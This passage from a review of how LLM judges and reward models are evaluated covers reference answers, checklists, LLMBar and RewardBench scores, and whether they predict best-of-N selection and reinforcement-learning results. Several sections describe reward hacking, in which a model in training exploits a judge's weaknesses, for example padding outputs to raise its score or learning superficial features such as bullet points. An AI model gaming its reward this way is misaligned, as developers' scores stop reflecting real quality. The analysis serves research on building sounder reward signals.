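Replacing the judge's own reference answer with GPT-4o's made almost no difference on the adversarial set when the prompt lacked instructions for using it. The new prompt includes instructions to check facts against the reference, assess how closely each response matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it. With these instructions, the reference added about seven points on the adversarial set and six on MT-Bench. Across the study's five datasets, accuracy rose from 72.3% with direct comparison to 79.1% with the reference and new prompt.

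The quality of the reference matters too, at least for a strong judge. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 83.2% over four datasets without a reference, 83.4% with references from a weak 7-billion-parameter model and 85.6% with GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, it averaged 87.6%, less than a point higher than with direct comparison.

The study also reports that strong judges improve when a person edits the references they use. GPT-4o's accuracy on the adversarial set rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after an expert, without seeing the responses, rewrote the references for 23 pairs. The test was tilted towards improvement because GPT-4o had previously misjudged all 23 pairs, so new references could hardly make its results on them worse. GPT-4.1 improved by a similar amount, from 86.7% to 88.6%, which is somewhat better evidence because the researchers did not choose the pairs from its errors.

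### Checklists

In IF-RewardBench, judges ranked responses better when they marked each requirement on a checklist than when they compared whole responses. With the checklist, GLM-4.6's correlation rose from 0.270 to 0.422, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.054 to 0.238. Strong judges gained less, with Gemini 3 Flash's correlation rising from 0.513 to 0.572.

The checklist helped the strongest judges on longer conversations and system prompts. On single messages, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse with the checklist (0.561) than without it (0.589), and GPT-5 mini did about the same.

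Wen and colleagues' comparison changes several things at once. A judge with a checklist sees one response at a time, so some of the gain could come from scoring responses separately. The checklist also specifies which requirements count, including whether the system prompt or the user takes priority. People corrected the checklist and then used it to make the gold labels. A judge in ordinary use would have to work from an uncorrected checklist or write its own, and would probably gain less.

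### Better judgement or the test's own convention?

A prompt can also raise a judge's score by revealing how the test was labeled. This may be true of LLMBar's second rule, that outputs should contain no more and no less than the instruction asks for. The prompt for writing criteria repeats the rule, and the reference response comes from a model told to be concise. Since the worse response in an adversarial pair is often the longer one, a judge could gain from all three additions just by favoring long responses less.

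Some results fit this explanation. The new prompt in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* specifies "only a brief effective response" unless the instruction calls for an explanation. Without a reference, this prompt raised accuracy on the adversarial set by 6.1 points and lowered it on MT-Bench by 3.7. ReIFE reports a similar contrast for GPT-4o, which scored 84.5% on the adversarial set and 79.8% on MT-Bench with a direct prompt based on LLMBar's, but 70.2% and 83.7% with the prompt from AlpacaEval, a test that compares chatbots' general answers.

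These prompts differ in more than their instructions about length, and a lower score on MT-Bench is hard to interpret. The judge may be penalizing useful detail, or it may favor longer answers less than human voters do.

The convention cannot explain all the gains in accuracy. Criteria and a reference greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on the base-9 additions, where the prompt already stated the rule and the task was to check arithmetic. The new prompt, without a reference, also raised accuracy by 3.4 points on HREF, a separate collection of human-labelled comparisons.

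Zeng and colleagues always used their three rules together, so their results do not show how much the second rule contributed. A direct test would remove only that rule and compare the results on pairs where the better response is shorter and pairs where it is longer. If the rule helped when the better response was shorter and did equal harm when it was longer, it would have replaced a preference for long responses with a preference for short ones.

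## Do these scores predict how useful a judge is in practice?

A judge's score on these tests is a fair predictor of how well it will pick the best response from a batch, but a much weaker predictor of how good a model will become when developers train it on the judge's verdicts. The main reason is that the judge evaluates different responses in each use.

### What a judge has to compare

To compare models, evaluators have the judge read different models' responses to the same prompts, then add up its verdicts. Natural pairs most closely resemble this task, and random mistakes on individual pairs largely cancel out. Frick and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one prompt, agreed with users on only 67.3% of pairs, yet its ranking of 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.97 with the users' ranking. With another prompt, its agreement fell only to 65.3%, but the correlation fell to 0.85.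 Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with users on 65.7% of pairs and still reached 0.97. Mistakes that repeatedly favor the same chatbots evidently distort the ranking more than the same number of mistakes spread evenly.

In best-of-N selection, a judge chooses among N responses from one model to one prompt. The program-checked pairs in Preference Proxy Evaluations and the ranked responses in IF-RewardBench resemble this setting. LLMBar's adversarial pairs do not, because a model rarely answers a different question in one of its N attempts. The judge also needs to be right mainly about the best responses, since confusing the ninth-best with the twelfth does not change which one it selects.

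Reinforcement learning starts from similar batches, but training on the scores then makes the model produce more of whatever the judge rated highly. Pairs collected beforehand therefore gradually stop resembling the outputs the judge scores.

### Why searching finds a judge's mistakes

The best argument for adversarial tests is that selection and training favor responses the judge overrates. Frick and colleagues write that a larger batch of responses is more likely to contain a correct one, but also more likely to contain one that exploits the reward model.

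Suppose 1% of a model's responses are attractive failures, which the judge always prefers to anything else. A random pair contains one of them about 2% of the time, so they would barely affect the judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs. But the judge will choose a failure whenever a batch of N contains at least one, which happens with probability

1 − 0.99^N.

This is about 15% for the best of 16 and about 63% for the best of 100. It rises because the larger search gives the judge more chances to make the same mistake, not because the judge has become worse.

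The calculation assumes that the responses are independent, that every prompt has the same failure rate, and that the judge prefers a failure to even the best genuine response. The result depends heavily on the last two assumptions.

| Assumption | Best of 16 is a failure | Best of 100 is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% failures on every prompt, always preferred | 15% | 63% |
| 10% failures on one prompt in ten, none on the rest | 8% | 10% |
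| 1% failures, but the judge rates another 3% of responses, all good, just as highly | 12% | 25% |

In the second row, the search can go wrong only on the 10% of prompts that produce failures. In the third, failures make up a quarter of the responses with the top score, so the judge picks a failure at most a quarter of the time, however large the batch. In a very large batch, how often the judge picks a failure depends on the share of failures among the responses it scores highest, which may be much higher or lower than their share among all responses.

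Training needs a separate argument, because a rare response has little influence on it at first. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient methods, the usual family of algorithms for this kind of training. In the simplest version of their model, where responses share no features, the push towards a response is

its current probability × (its score − the average score).

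A failure with a probability of 1% and a score one point above average gets a push of 0.01. A mediocre response with a probability of 30% and a score only 0.2 above average gets 0.06, so training moves towards the mediocre response first. Shang and colleagues prove that if the judge is wrong only about sufficiently improbable responses, training on its scores gives nearly the same model as training on the true scores. The selection argument is therefore weaker for short training runs. For longer runs, though, the guarantee requires the failures to have been exponentially rarer at the start. The proof also covers only one prompt and a much simpler model than a neural network. A real model can learn a general habit, such as padding its answers, from many prompts at once, and then the habit isn't rare.

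There is evidence that judges' weaknesses get exploited. In Frick and colleagues' tests on programming problems, many reward models began to pick worse answers as the number of candidates grew. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports training one model with reward models of several sizes. With the smallest, at 7 billion parameters, the model tended to raise its score by writing longer outputs. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, length stayed much more stable. These faults involved length and code, however, so LLMBar's off-topic answers may be a poor guide to what a model would exploit next.

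### Choosing the best of eight

For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues tested directly whether judges select responses that follow instructions. They sampled 300 new instructions from an online chat platform, collected eight responses to each, and had people mark the responses against checklists, as they had for the benchmark. Fifteen judges then each chose one response per instruction. The researchers scored each judge by the average share of requirements that its chosen responses met. When several responses tied for a judge's top score, they used the average share for the tied responses.

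The table shows six of the judges when they compared whole responses without a checklist.

| Judge | LLMBar Adversarial | IF-RewardBench correlation | Requirements met by its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 0.456 | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 0.513 | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.1% | 0.288 | 83.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 88.1% | 0.133 | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.1% | 0.041 | 81.5% |
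| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 0.000 | 79.6% |

The responses selected by the 15 judges met between 79.6% and 85.7% of requirements. Llama 3.1 8B ranked IF-RewardBench's responses no better than chance, so its result of 79.6% is probably close to what random selection would give. GPT-5 mini's selections scored only six points higher, but they broke 30% fewer requirements (14.3% instead of 20.4%).

DeepSeek V3.2 and Skywork tie on LLMBar's adversarial set, but IF-RewardBench correctly ranks DeepSeek higher. The responses DeepSeek chose met 1.8 percentage points more of the requirements. Skywork and Qwen 2.5 7B are 27 points apart on LLMBar, yet the responses they chose met almost the same share of the requirements. With 300 instructions, these small differences in requirements met could be partly due to chance.

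Over all 15 judges, LLMBar still predicts the selection results reasonably well. Kendall's correlation between its scores and those results, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.63, compared with about 0.61 for the Precise Instruction Following part of RewardBench 2 and about 0.83 for IF-RewardBench. Among the ten judges that scored above 80% on LLMBar, the correlation drops to 0.44 for LLMBar and is 0.78 for IF-RewardBench. This fits with LLMBar being nearly saturated among good judges.

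IF-RewardBench had an advantage in this comparison because Wen and colleagues used the same 16 models, the same way of marking responses and the same way of running the judges in both the benchmark and the selection test. Its advantage might be smaller on a selection test that someone else designed.

Their results also show that a developer who used IF-RewardBench to choose between judging methods would have picked the worse one for most of the judges tested. All 12 prompted judges ranked the benchmark's responses better with a checklist than without one, but in the selection test, eight of them chose worse responses with the checklist. GPT-5 mini's result fell from 85.7% to 83.8%, and GLM-4.6's from 83.7% to 81.7%. Ties are a likely cause. A lenient judge that marks every requirement as met for four of the eight responses cannot choose between those four, whereas a judge that compares them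 in pairs may identify the best one.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

Malik and colleagues ran a larger selection experiment for RewardBench 2, with 113 reward models. A version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests. The tests cover mathematics, programming, factual questions, reasoning, general chat and verifiable constraints (IFEval). Each reward model selected the response it rated highest, and the researchers scored the selected responses as if they were Tulu 3's final answers.

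Average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with average results after selection. This is strong, but both averages cover many skills, and the correlation was noticeably weaker for IFEval, the test closest to instruction following. Results on IFEval also had little connection with results on the other six tests, so Malik and colleagues think the skill it tests is more separate from the others. Whether or not they are right, 0.87 is too optimistic for a developer who mainly wants constraints obeyed.

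Using a weak model to write the responses also matters. The researchers tried stronger models, but these got so many of their 16 answers right that a reward model's choice made little difference, and the results on different tests stopped agreeing with one another. That was a sensible reason to leave them out of the experiment, but it means the benchmark predicts best when choosing among responses can help most. A developer with a strong model may see almost no benefit from a better-scoring judge.

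### Training with reinforcement learning

In the same paper, Malik and colleagues used the 17 reward models from their comparison of benchmarks to train Tulu with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then measured each trained model's average score on nine tests. Before this training, Tulu averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | Original *RewardBench* | RewardBench 2 | After best-of-16 | After training |
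|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 76.2–85.9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Deliberately poor | 3 | 21.9–67.9 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a different model, or trained on different prompts | 5 | 87.1–89.3 | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

Very low scores were a useful warning, since training with the worst reward model lowered the trained model's average to 38.0. Above that level, higher scores didn't lead to better trained models. The nine reward models in the first row differed by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the models trained with them finished within 1.2 points of one another. The reward model with the highest score, 72.6, raised the trained model's average by only 0.4 points.

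The three poor reward models again inflate the overall correlation. Based on the published scores, it is about 0.72 for all 17 and about −0.72 without those three. Leaving them out also lowers the correlation with best-of-16 results, but it stays positive, at about 0.65.

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last row to a mismatch between the reward models and the PPO training setup. Three of the reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which belongs to a different line of models from the Tulu model in training. The other two had learned from preference data whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The researchers conclude that a developer should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to the model in training, instead of downloading the reward model itself. Their explanation fits the data, and repeating the runs with a different training setting didn't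 remove the gap. But it rests on five reward models, and the three built on Llama also had the highest scores on RewardBench 2, so it is hard to separate the effect of a mismatch from other differences between Llama and Tulu.

The researchers also reported the best version saved during each training run. A careful developer would use that version, but its results don't show whether the model got worse later, as the selection argument predicts it would.

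### Training judged by users

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then tested whether people would like the trained models. The original Llama model first wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers used each reward model's top-ranked response as the chosen response and a lower-ranked one as the rejected response. They then trained the copies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models.

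The table shows the resulting ratings beside the reward models' accuracy on two kinds of pairs with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a rating of 1178 without this training.

| Reward model | Maths pairs | IFEval pairs | Rating of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 62% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 71% | 57% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 64% | 1204 |
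| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 62% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 71% | 58% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 54% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70% | 62% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 63% | 1172 |

Four of the nine models scored slightly below the untrained one, but the differences were within the margin of error. On the usual scale for such ratings, the 44-point gap between the best and worst models means that users would prefer the best one about 56% of the time.

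Accuracy on the pairs that users had voted on was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Among the objective tests, mathematics predicted them best. Its correlation with the ratings, calculated from the rounded accuracies in the table, is about 0.75, compared with only 0.16 for IFEval. A judge's ability to recognise a broken constraint thus had little correlation with how much people liked the model it trained. The ability may still be useful, since few users count words before they vote and their votes may not reflect whether a model got better at following precise instructions.

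A judge's ability to rank the 20 chatbots correctly had almost no correlation with the ratings. A judge can work well for a leaderboard but poorly for training, because it can put chatbots in the right order while making many mistakes on the individual pairs used for training.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average score did. They suggest that a model in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. This supports the selection argument and is another reason to look separately at a judge's score on adversarial or precise-constraint pairs.

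Nine reward models are very few for all these comparisons. With nine observations, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also looked at many combinations of measure and category, so some would have shown high correlations by chance. Some of the paper's authors had helped build the two Athene models that came first, although the voters could not have known this.

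### The original *RewardBench* and its LLMBar pairs

Among the nine reward models, those with higher scores on the original *RewardBench* tended to get lower user ratings, which is the most awkward result for LLMBar. Frick and colleagues describe *RewardBench* as the only earlier benchmark for reward models used in this kind of training. It has 2,985 pairs in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Many of the pairs come from existing tests, including MT-Bench, and Chat Hard includes LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

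The same pattern appears in Malik and colleagues' results. Apart from the three deliberately poor reward models, the five with the highest scores on *RewardBench* produced the five worst models after PPO.

Neither result shows that LLMBar's pairs are misleading. Those pairs make up only about a tenth of *RewardBench*, and the correlation is for the whole benchmark. Frick and colleagues also chose their nine reward models partly for high *RewardBench* scores. Among models selected this way, the remaining differences in score are small and may reflect tuning to the test or unrelated traits. A score can therefore be good at excluding bad reward models but useless or even misleading for choosing among good ones.

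### Why accuracy can miss what matters

A more controlled experiment, by a different group from the one behind IF-RewardBench, supports the contrast between selection and training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect judges of it, which gave them 90 pairs of standard and judge in which they knew the true quality of every response.

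Judges' accuracy on prompts and responses from *RewardBench* had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results after best-of-N selection and 0.61 after PPO. Judges with similar accuracy often led to quite different results. The experiment may even overstate how well accuracy predicts results, since reversing labels at random produces errors that are less systematic than those caused by a real judge's bias toward long answers.

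Wen, Lou and colleagues compare their results with a simple model in which a judge's score r is the true quality r* plus random noise z:

r = r* + z.

Let d be the variance of r* divided by the variance of r. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions and are independent, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π.

The value of d is also the fraction of a high score's lead over the average that reflects true quality, on average. At 75% accuracy, d is 0.5, so a response that the judge scores two points above average is, on average, one point above average in true quality. At 90% accuracy, d is about 0.90. In this model, accuracy alone determines how useful a judge is, and selecting higher-scored responses always improves true quality on average.

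Some of the reward models behaved like this, but with others true quality fell as the search grew larger. In those models, the errors must be concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, because noise spread evenly over all responses can't cause such a fall.

Two hypothetical judges could both be right on 90% of random pairs but differ greatly in how well they choose the best of 16 responses. Suppose the first makes mistakes only between responses of nearly equal quality. Its choice will always be close to the best. The second ranks responses perfectly, except that it puts one kind of terrible response, which makes up 5.3% of the total, above everything else. It will choose a terrible response about 58% of the time. Accuracy on random pairs doesn't reveal this difference, but an adversarial test could if it included that kind of response.

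Wen, Lou and colleagues found that scores on pairs of a middling and a poor response correlated most strongly with best-of-N results, but pairs of a very good and a middling response worked better for PPO, probably because training pushes the model towards responses near the top. In many LLMBar pairs, the worse response fails the instruction completely, so these pairs poorly represent the later stages of successful training.

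### Independent studies from 2026

IF-RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations each validate their own benchmark, so the researchers had reason to choose settings in which it would do well, although Malik and colleagues did publish a result that limits theirs, RewardBench 2. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on individual users' tastes, predicts practical results better than the two alternatives it was compared with, but still weakly, with rank correlations of only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO.

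Two outside studies have since tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts training results, and both found a weak connection. One of them, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compared two judges that explain their verdicts. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 on RewardBench 2 and 65.2 on the user votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations, and RRM-32B scored 88.5 and 65.1. The researchers used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the reward rose steadily both times. But the model kept improving on outside tests only when trained with Qwen3-14B. Its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

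Lai and colleagues think the judges' reasons explain the difference. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. A model trained with such a judge may learn to add bullet points. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the real difference between the responses, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

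Across the judges in the study, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.38 with results after training. The correlation rose to 0.92 when a verdict counted only if the reason was also right. The higher figure is tentative because it comes from a handful of judges, some of which the researchers had trained to give better reasons, and because another model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which reasons were right. A judge's written explanation may also differ from what produced its verdict.

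The same study shows that a model can improve generally without getting much better at following precise instructions. The table gives the trained model's scores with the judge that produced the best overall average and with plain Qwen3-8B as the judge.

| Test | Before training | Best overall judge | Qwen3-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2 (difficult chat prompts) | 26.5 | 60.2 | 46.6 |
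| IFBench (precise constraints) | 32.0 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight tests | 53.9 | 61.7 | 58.1 |

The paper lists full results for six trained models, and only the one in the last column improved on IFBench. A judge can therefore be useful for training in general without improving the kind of instruction following that programs can check.

In the other study, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2. They used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality, both to label the pairs and to measure the results. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Disagreement about what counts as a good response can't explain this, because the same reward model set the standard for both.

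According to their theory, one reason is that a model in training moves away from responses with below-average scores, so it makes little difference if the judge puts two such responses in the wrong order. Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version of accuracy that does not count a mistake when every worse response in the item scored below the model's average. It usually predicted training results better, but its correlations with them were also below 0.4.

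Some of a judge's errors can even help training. If a mediocre response is common and the best one is rare, an accurate judge rewards the mediocre one, and the model may keep producing it for a long time. A judge that wrongly scores the mediocre response low avoids this.

The problem can occur with verifiable constraints, even though the marks are correct. Shang and colleagues trained a small model on prompts with two constraints from IFBench. One version of the training gave half a point for each constraint the model met, and the other gave credit only when a response met both. When the model could already meet one constraint much more often than the other, half points sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. The stricter reward was not always better, and it fails if the model almost never meets both constraints at the start of training.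 An accurate judge's usefulness for training therefore depends partly on how developers turn its marks into rewards.

### Long tasks

All of these experiments use answers to prompts. Models now also work as agents that carry out tasks with many steps, and a judge may have to decide whether an agent broke an instruction at step 3 of 200 and then corrected the mistake. Only seven of IF-RewardBench's 842 instructions come from a collection about agents. Malik and colleagues mention separate benchmarks for judges of agents, including web agents. A high score on LLMBar or IF-RewardBench is at best indirect evidence that a judge can evaluate agents well, because the judge must find the relevant action in a long record before deciding whether that action followed the instruction.
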